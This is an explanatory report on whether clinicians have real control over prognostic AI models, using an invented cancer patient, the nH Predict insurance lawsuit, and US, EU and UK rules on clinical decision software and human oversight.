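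The experiments in which clinicians saw a model's prediction used written cases and mostly concerned diagnosis. Clinicians did better with a good model than alone, and worse with a badly biased one, but they rarely did better than a good model by itself. A clinician reading a case on a screen can't examine the patient or talk to the family, so she loses most chances of finding a decisive fact that the model lacks. She also has no other patients waiting, so she has more time to question a wrong prediction than she would on a ward.

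The outcome trials described earlier compare care with a model to care without one, so they do not show whether patients benefit when clinicians override the model. To find out, researchers would have to assign some clinicians to follow a model's recommendation and others to decide freely after seeing it. A hospital could run that trial now for a low-risk choice, such as which patients to call for an earlier appointment.

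## Why leave the final decision with a clinician, and when is that control real?

Clinician control can take three forms. A veto lets a clinician set the model's output aside, and her decision stands. A duty to review means that nobody acts on the output until a clinician has examined the case. A route of appeal lets the output take effect by default, and a clinician looks at it only if somebody objects. The phrase "human in the loop" can cover all three, although they take very different amounts of staff time and catch different mistakes.

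An invented patient helps show which form each argument supports. Irene is 74 and has cancer that has spread. A prognostic model gives her a 30% chance of living another year. She and her oncologist must choose between chemotherapy and comfort care, which relieves symptoms such as pain without trying to slow the cancer.

### What the oncologist can add

The oncologist may know something that is missing from the model's data. Suppose Irene's albumin, a blood protein that is often low in dying patients, was low last week only because of an infection that has since cleared. The model would still lower her forecast. This is a case of Meehl's broken leg, and it justifies a veto because the oncologist can name the missing fact. A general feeling that 30% is too low does not justify one, because she would only be weighing the same information differently from the model. Most judges in the American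 bail study did worse than the formula when they did that. This argument does not require a doctor to review every case. If one question about recent infections would catch most of these exceptions, a nurse could ask it and refer only the patients who answer yes.

The 30% is also based on similar patients who received the treatments their doctors chose, but Irene has to compare two treatments. Suppose nearly all of those patients had chemotherapy, so 30% is roughly her chance with it, and a trial suggests that her chance with comfort care would be 20%. Someone has to consider the second number for every patient, which supports a duty to review each case. It supports a veto less well, because an oncologist who rejects the 30% still hasn't compared the treatments. The argument would be much weaker if developers built and properly tested a model that predicted survival under each option, which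 hardly any have done.

Even two accurate numbers would not settle the choice. Let B be the value Irene places on being alive in a year, and H the burden to her of months of infusions, nausea and hospital visits. Chemotherapy is worthwhile for her if

(0.30 − 0.20) × B > H

or, in words, if the burden is less than a tenth of what being alive in a year is worth to her. The formula is crude, since it ignores any months gained before or after the one-year mark and any relief that chemotherapy brings. But no amount of patient data can supply B and H. If Irene's first grandchild is due in ten months, she may accept a great deal of nausea. If she watched her husband spend his last months in hospital, she may refuse all of it. Another patient with the same scan, the same blood results and the same 30% could reasonably choose the opposite.

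This is the best reason not to let a survival estimate choose the treatment, but it makes the final decision Irene's, not her oncologist's. It requires the oncologist to have a conversation in every case, which a veto doesn't guarantee. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians without the model and its reminders seldom documented such conversations, even with high-risk patients. A hospital that leaves the choice to its doctors without checking whether they ask patients what they want may only be replacing the model's default with the doctors' own preferences. If Irene were in a coma, the doctor would have to ask her relatives or look for a written statement of her wishes.

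Irene's family may later want to know why she did not have chemotherapy. Nobody can discipline or sue a program, so a person or an organisation has to answer. The developer can answer for the formula, the hospital for buying it and setting the threshold, and the oncologist for how she used it with Irene. To explain her part, the oncologist needs to know roughly which facts produced the estimate and which ones the model ignored. Sarah Meredith's liver doctors did not know this about the score that ranked her. The need for accountability is therefore a reason to provide an appeal to somebody who can give reasons and change the outcome. It is only an indirect reason to give the doctor a veto, because it is unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she could not change.

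Finally, the oncologist may notice that the model does not fit Irene, for instance because her rare tumour type was absent from the developers' data. That is a good reason to give the oncologist a veto, but a weak reason to have clinicians review every case, because they often miss such faults, as the experiment with deliberately biased models showed. The people who noticed the faults in the Toronto ultrasound model and the UK liver score were looking at many patients at once. Software can check whether Irene's age and diagnosis fall within the range of the development data before it displays a number. A clinician who does spot a fault in one case also needs a way to have the model switched off for other patients, because a veto affects only that case.

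### The case for taking the veto away

If the model judges better than the clinician, overrides lead to avoidable deaths. At City of Hope, clinicians were right in about 31% of the cases where they and the model disagreed. If clinicians overrode the model in every disagreement, 100 overrides would correct 31 errors and introduce 69, for a net increase of 38. If one in 20 of those 38 errors led to a preventable death, the hospital would lose about two patients per 100 overrides so that its doctors could make the final decision, and few patients would agree to that if someone explained it to them.

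Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything in the arguments for control. If the oncologist knows about the infection, she can enter it and let the formula weigh it. Researchers can estimate the treatment effect better than she can. Irene can state her aims, and she may answer a questionnaire more frankly than she would answer a doctor who visibly hopes she will continue treatment. The clinician would collect the information and the formula would determine the conclusion, much as Meehl proposed.

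Clinicians also differ in their judgments: the experts who reviewed deaths after cardiac arrest often disagreed about whether a patient might have recovered. Irene's treatment may therefore depend on who is on duty. A doctor who knows her well won't necessarily predict better, since the doctors in the hospice study forecast less accurately the longer they had known the patient. A model can be biased too, but it applies the same formula to everyone, so researchers can measure its bias across thousands of patients. An oncologist might need a whole career to make enough comparable decisions for anyone to detect her bias.

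The argument is convincing where everyone agrees on what counts as an error, such as when a ward decides which patient a nurse should check first. It is much weaker for Irene, because the 31% figure refers to forecasts of death within three months, and an accurate forecast does not determine whether she should have chemotherapy. If she declines treatment that would have raised her chance of living a year, nobody has made a mistake. The argument also needs evidence that patients do better when clinicians must follow a model, which the trials described earlier did not test.

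Another worry is that review becomes a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the supervising expected of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person nominally checks the result, and that they shift responsibility from the agency and the vendor to that person.

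Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who has to sign off 60 recommendations in an hour is in this position. People will ask why she missed the error if she approves a wrong one, or why she ignored the evidence if she rejects a right one. Green wants organisations to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the people who will oversee it can actually do so. He does not conclude that they should remove the human.

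### Dividing the work

Some recent proposals give the doctor and the AI different tasks instead of asking one to check the other. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in 2025. In one version the AI starts the work and the radiologist finishes it, and in another the radiologist goes first. In a third, software sorts the cases, and the AI reads some scans alone while radiologists read the rest. Google researchers tested a related arrangement the same year with patient actors. Their system, g-AMIE, took the patient's history and drafted a diagnosis and a plan, but it could not give individual medical advice until a doctor had reviewed the draft.

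For Irene, the work would divide fairly naturally. The model would supply the forecast, the oncologist would compare the treatments and talk with her, and Irene would choose. The oncologist could report the infection as a fact to include, but she would not adjust the 30% by feel. This would avoid many of the bad overrides that come from second-guessing a forecast and leave the oncologist more time for the part of the decision the model does not address.

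Sorting the cases is riskier. It works only if the software correctly identifies the easy ones, and a model used outside its range may be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. Doctors who see only the hard cases also get less practice in recognising a normal one. At the handover, the model's inputs may go unchecked if the oncologist assumes that someone has already checked them and the model's operators assume that she will.

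### nH Predict

An insurance dispute shows how hard it is to tell real review from nominal review. nH Predict is a program that compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

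STAT's journalists were Pulitzer finalists for their reporting on the program. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces the reporting's opening case, about Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, which was Security Health Plan and not UnitedHealth, stopped paying, although she lived alone.

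Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Status Report* (2025) that UnitedHealth improperly delegated its review of claims to nH Predict.

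The most serious allegation about human review is that staff were pressed to follow the algorithm's forecasts. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter, whose newsletter is critical of insurers, adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a single forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. A nurse held to that margin could examine a patient thoroughly and still have almost no room to act on what she found.

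UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the forecast to plan the patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review, though they make the final choice of date. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s, reports that a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, called the tool a guide and said that the lawsuit had no merit.

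Even if all of this is accurate, the forecast could still affect when care ends. If coordinators use the predicted discharge date to schedule reviews of whether patients still need care, they will review a patient with a forecast of 17 days sooner than one with a forecast of 30. The forecast will then have influenced whose stay the medical director examines and when, even if she never sees it.

### What investigators have found

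*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the increase. They cover requests to enter a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays early. The Senate staff treat 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of handling these requests, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth began in July 2019, which would mean that refusals were still rare in its first months. The staff call the numbers troubling whether software or human discretion produced them.

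The same report has better evidence of how software affects human reviewers, though it concerns a different program. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff to review. Minutes of an internal committee record that cases took less time and that clinicians using the model refused more of them. The company said the clinicians had found evidence against the requests that the original review had missed. That may be right, or the model may have steered them towards refusal. The refusal rate alone can't show which, and a hospital that introduces a model should expect the same ambiguity unless it has someone recheck a sample of cases without the software.

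The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many people have quoted the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it does not measure that, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a refusal after receiving new documents.

Official figures on appeals are less extreme. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed refusals issued by naviHealth. For every 1,000 refusals, patients and their doctors appealed 180, insurers reversed about 171 of those, and nobody challenged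 the other 820. If more than about a fifth of those 820 were also wrong, more wrong refusals went unchallenged than were reversed on appeal.

These reversals are weak evidence about nH Predict. UnitedHealth states that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If so, people working without the forecast issued refusals that were almost always overturned on appeal, so removing an algorithm does not by itself make human review careful.

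Two senators from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited an even higher reversal rate for UnitedHealthcare, 99.7%, in a July letter to the company. They asked whether company policy still barred AI from making the final decision to refuse care, and what the company had done since October 2025 to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing its clinicians.

### The state of the lawsuit

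By late 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict ended anyone's coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law pre-empts them. He let the contract claims proceed because the company's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, which it could do without judging whether the forecasts were accurate.

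The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but it required UnitedHealth to disclose much of the evidence that would help settle the question. The company must produce documents on whether developers designed the program to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI review board oversaw the program, and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The personnel records are probably more useful than the code for judging whether the human review was real.

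At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth Group to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026) three days later. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and had required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The September hearing reopened the timetable, so those dates may have changed.

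### What real control requires

A clinician has real control if she would decide differently when the facts about the patient were different, even if the model's output stayed the same. The arguments and the insurance dispute suggest seven conditions for such control, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She can only approve what she is shown | Indirect: doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer |
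| Authority | She sees an error and cannot correct it | Individual cases, such as the UK liver score |
| Independent information | She can only reread the model's own inputs | Fairly good: doctors' estimates improved the SUPPORT model's forecasts |
| Known model limits | She cannot tell which predictions to doubt | Discouraging: neither explanations nor AI training prevented harm from wrong advice |
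| Recorded reasons | Nobody learns which overrides helped | Good for finding patterns, as with medication warnings; no evidence on outcomes |
| No penalty for disagreement | She follows the model to protect herself | Press reports and allegations |
| Patient appeal | Mistakes that no clinician notices remain | Strong evidence that appeals reverse refusals, and that most people do not appeal |

No trial described here has varied clinicians' time, authority or freedom from penalties and measured what happened to patients. The case for these conditions rests mostly on logic, but the logic is strong. According to Potter, the complaint in a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a program let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, nothing in a patient's file could have changed the decision, however skilled the doctor was.

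Whether a clinician has independent information depends partly on her role. Irene's oncologist can examine her and ask what she wants. A physician at an insurance company decides from records that other people collected, so she will learn of a broken leg only if someone wrote it down. Both clinicians make the final decision, but most of the arguments for control apply only to the oncologist. When the clinician sees the model's estimate also matters. If the oncologist writes down her own estimate of 45% before she sees the model's 30%, she may look for a reason for the difference and find the infection. If she sees the 30% first, she may settle on a number close to it.

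Two of the conditions can work against each other. A hospital needs doctors to write down why they override the model so that it can learn from those cases, but if doctors must give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing becomes easier. Asking for a one-line reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that incentive. The hospital could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, which would take less time.

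A model's known limits are worth stating, even though general training on the weaknesses of AI has not protected doctors from bad advice. Unlike a general course, a notice that the developers' data included no patients with Irene's tumour type would warn the oncologist that today's prediction may be wrong. A hospital could test whether such notices work by giving clinicians past cases in which the model's prediction is known to have been wrong. The same exercise would show whether clinicians can catch the model's mistakes at all. The share of predictions they override would not show this, because a low share could mean that the model is usually right or that nobody is checking.

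Time limits how much control a hospital can give its clinicians. The children's unit in Philadelphia would have received roughly 20 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all properly would take a clinician more than three hours a day, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. A quick check is enough for an alert that only prompts a nurse to look at a child, and staff should be free to ignore it when they have a reason. A decision to withhold chemotherapy or end nursing care should get the full review, because a mistake would harm the patient, who may die before they can contest it.

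For the same reason, an appeal cannot replace that review. People who have just left hospital or are close to death will struggle to contest a decision, and most of the patients in the inspector general's data did not appeal. An appeal that takes weeks also does little for someone who must pay for each day in a nursing home while waiting. An appeal works best as a second safeguard, with care continuing until someone has heard the case. Irene should not have to appeal to get chemotherapy, and her oncologist has to ask even if she never raises the subject.

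## What do laws and regulators require?

Most rules on prognostic models are based on the assumption that a clinician will check the output, but they differ on what the check involves. Hardly any set a minimum accuracy for models. In the United States, the rules on who decides are stricter for insurers than for hospitals.

### When the FDA treats a model as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the law's four conditions. To avoid regulation as a device, software must meet all of them:

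- It does not analyse medical images, signals from sensors or laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

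The fourth condition is the closest American device law comes to a rule on who makes the final decision. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the model. From this, a doctor should be able to judge whether the patients used to develop the model resemble hers and for whom its performance is poor or unknown. The software should also flag any missing or unexpected values for her patient.

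The guidance gives an example of a program that counts as a device, so its developer would normally need the FDA's permission to sell it. The program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and according to its label, the developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It counts as a device because doctors cannot tell from the label whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most for a recommendation.

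The developer has to disclose the validation results, but the guidance sets no minimum standard that the results must meet. A model whose developer discloses little can therefore face more scrutiny than an equally inaccurate model that is openly documented.

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly. The table shows how this affects some prognostic models.

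| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same data | Device |
| Estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant, to help plan treatment with the patient | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
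| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
| Predicts hospitalization for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate | Device |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device |

Judging by these examples, the sepsis and deterioration alerts described earlier would be devices, while many models that predict outcomes months or years ahead would not need review. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to pursue. It is more permissive than the 2022 version, which treated a risk score for a specific disease as grounds for regulation. According to National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, although urgency still counts under the fourth.

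The FDA's approach relies on clinicians to notice a bad recommendation if they have the right documents and enough time. There is reason to doubt that they will, because explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled in the experiment with deliberately biased models.

### A label that disappears on 28 December

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review.

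Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's blog commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, the training data, how the developer validated the tool and how well it performs. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty applies to tools supplied as part of the certified software. It therefore never covered models that hospitals had built for themselves.

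ONC has abolished the requirement in its HTI-5 rule. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers must still meet the requirement until then. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that HTI-5 also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

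Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the labels' actual readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety.

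The commenters have the better argument, because a hospital committee needs a list of training data to decide whether a model is worth testing locally, even if a night-shift doctor has little use for one. FDA review is also a poor substitute for this disclosure, because the agency does not review the long-horizon models that fall outside its device rules. In its guidance, the FDA still expects developers of these models to disclose validation results to clinicians, but no federal official checks those disclosures before a hospital installs the model. After December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract.

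### Discrimination by clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American hospitals. A 2024 rule under that section applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers simple formulas and flowcharts as well as machine learning, whether the hospital bought the tool or built it.

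Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not forbid these inputs. Almost every mortality model uses age, and leaving it out would usually make the predictions worse.

The duty to search depends on a model's inputs, so it may not cover a model that works badly for a group the inputs don't explicitly identify. A racial gap like the one in the Philadelphia deterioration model's results can appear even if race is not an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital may never look for the problem. The rule also doesn't require calibration checks, subgroup results or any other particular test.

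### Insurers may not leave a refusal to software

Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the nH Predict dispute, face more specific rules on who decides. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In answers to insurers' questions in February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said a plan may use software to predict how long someone will need nursing care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

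Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by state-regulated health plans and insurers may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. The software also may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group. Every prognostic model learns its weights from a group, so in practice the insurer has to consider the patient's own circumstances as well. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict refusals by software.

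These laws protect patients only against refusals. An insurer may let software approve a request, presumably because an approval rarely harms the patient. The laws also don't require evidence that the software predicts accurately.

Figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, suggest that human review can make a large difference to how many requests are approved. Software helps decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, and the software companies receive part of the savings from denials. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The software may have referred cases to them that it could not settle, so this is not an error rate. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four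 of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

### European device law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. It counts software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and the listed purposes include prediction and prognosis. It has no exemption like the American one for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations.

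The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision based on it could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must show with clinical data that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and must keep collecting data once it is on sale. For class III, the evidence normally includes a clinical investigation, which does not have to be randomised.

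Article 5(5) of the MDR lets hospitals use devices they build themselves without assessment by a notified body. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital needs a quality management system, documentation of the design and performance, and a public declaration. The hospital must review experience from clinical use and correct faults. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level, and it may not pass the device to another legal entity.

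### The AI Act's oversight rule starts in 2028

The AI Act adds a second set of duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI-enabled devices that a notified body must assess. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, these are the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That covers several of the conditions for real control discussed in the previous section. Neither article specifies how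 much time a doctor should have for each case or requires anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes.

Hospitals and manufacturers do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national systems for assessing products were late. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including those for emergency patient triage, must comply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

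The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Most of the AI Act may stop applying to medical devices before the 2028 date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR under which, according to Taylor Wessing, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against this change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but its concern is fair, because the device rules would need an equivalent to Article 14 if that article no longer applied directly. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)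 reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, such as explicit consent, are narrower for decisions that use health data. A decision about cancer treatment is clearly significant, so the dispute will usually be over whether it was based "solely" on automated processing.

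The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank made its decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

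A similar split can arise in medicine when a company supplies a risk score and a hospital or insurer acts on it. If staff almost always follow the score, the company cannot safely assume that a doctor's signature takes the score outside Article 22. The ruling does not specify how often people must depart from a score before they no longer draw strongly on it.

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, which the court strengthened in another credit case in February 2025. But Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions, so if Irene's oncologist truly makes the decision herself, Irene has a weaker claim to an explanation of the model and would have to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to inform her.

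### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies device regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law. Software with a medical purpose is a device under these regulations, but manufacturers can certify much of it themselves, whereas the MDR would require a notified body to certify it. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care, and its advice is due in 2026.

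The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This test is clearer than the original, because a doctor who signs every recommendation unread is plainly not meaningfully involved.

The UK liver score is a harder case because no clinician can change the ranking, but a surgeon accepts or refuses each offer. A lawyer could therefore argue that the surgeon makes the decision. But if a patient never receives an offer, the ranking has determined the outcome before any surgeon is involved.

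### Doctors' organisations and an exception in Utah

Professional bodies want doctors to keep control, although their statements are not law. The World Medical Association's statement on AI, revised in October 2025, calls for a physician in the loop. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists doctors. Its 2023 principles call for specified points at which a qualified person intervenes, and for a physician to apply her judgment earlier when the potential harm is greater. This is more useful than a general demand for human control, because a hospital can use it to decide where to put its limited staff time. Both organisations represent doctors, who have an interest in keeping control of decisions.

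Utah has allowed software to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval in each case. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic may use its software to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for patients with chronic conditions. The state waived some of its usual rules for the pilot, which excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the software refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

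The pilot is a weak precedent for prognostic models because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it for some time. When a model suggests that a patient should not have chemotherapy, nobody has yet made a comparable decision. But Utah's method of having doctors check every case until a set number is complete would also suit a hospital that wants to hand over a low-risk task.

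### One home-built model under three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital trains a gradient boosting model on its own records to estimate each cancer patient's risk of dying within a year. Oncologists see the estimate before they discuss chemotherapy with the patient. The hospital doesn't sell the model. The table shows the main duties if the hospital is in Ohio, France or England.

| | Ohio | France | England |
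|---|---|---|---|
| Device rules | Probably not enforced, if oncologists can review the model's basis | The MDR applies, with the exemption for hospital-built devices | Generally do not cover a device that a hospital makes for its own patients |
| Evidence before use | A description of the validation, with no minimum result | Documented safety and performance, without a notified body | A clinical safety case under NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
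| Role of the oncologist | Must not have to rely primarily on the model | Must take a real part in the decision | Must be meaningfully involved |
| Discrimination | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks from inputs such as age | General equality law | General equality law |

The Ohio hospital's legal position depends on details that its data scientists might consider minor. The FDA's lung transplant example resembles the hospital's model, but the example refers to published clinical evidence, and the hospital has only its own records. The model becomes a device if the team adds CT scans as an input, or if it adapts the model to predict death within a day and send an alarm. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice from registering with the FDA, but the rules do not make clear whether a large hospital system counts as such a practitioner.

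A French hospital has to do more before it starts. It cannot use the exemption if a company sells an equivalent model that works well enough for its patients. But the exemption appears to take the model out of the AI Act's high-risk class, because a device is high-risk under the Act only if it needs assessment by an outside body, and a hospital-built device does not. Article 14 would then not apply to the model even after August 2028, although it would apply to the same model from a company. A hospital-built model for emergency triage would still be high-risk, because the Act lists that use separately.

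In England, the NHS standards require a clinician trained in safety to oversee a record of possible hazards and how the hospital controls them. The standards are well suited to finding faults such as a program reading a missing blood result as zero, but they do not require a particular calibration slope or net benefit.

None of the three sets of rules specifically requires a silent trial, an impact study or a report that follows TRIPOD+AI. A French inspector could ask for the hospital's performance data, but in Ohio the hospital could start using the model without showing its validation results to any federal agency. The rules also don't require the hospital to record when oncologists override the estimate, so it could comply with all three sets and still not know whether the overrides help.

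The rules also make it harder for small hospitals to get a model from another hospital. If the French hospital gives its model to a rural hospital that belongs to a different legal entity, it loses the exemption and may need a notified body. In Ohio, a team that offers its model to other hospitals can no longer argue that it made the software only for its own practice. These limits protect patients from models that nobody has tested in their hospital. They also mean that a hospital with too few patients to build a model must usually buy one, and after 28 December an American vendor will no longer have to tell it how the model was validated.
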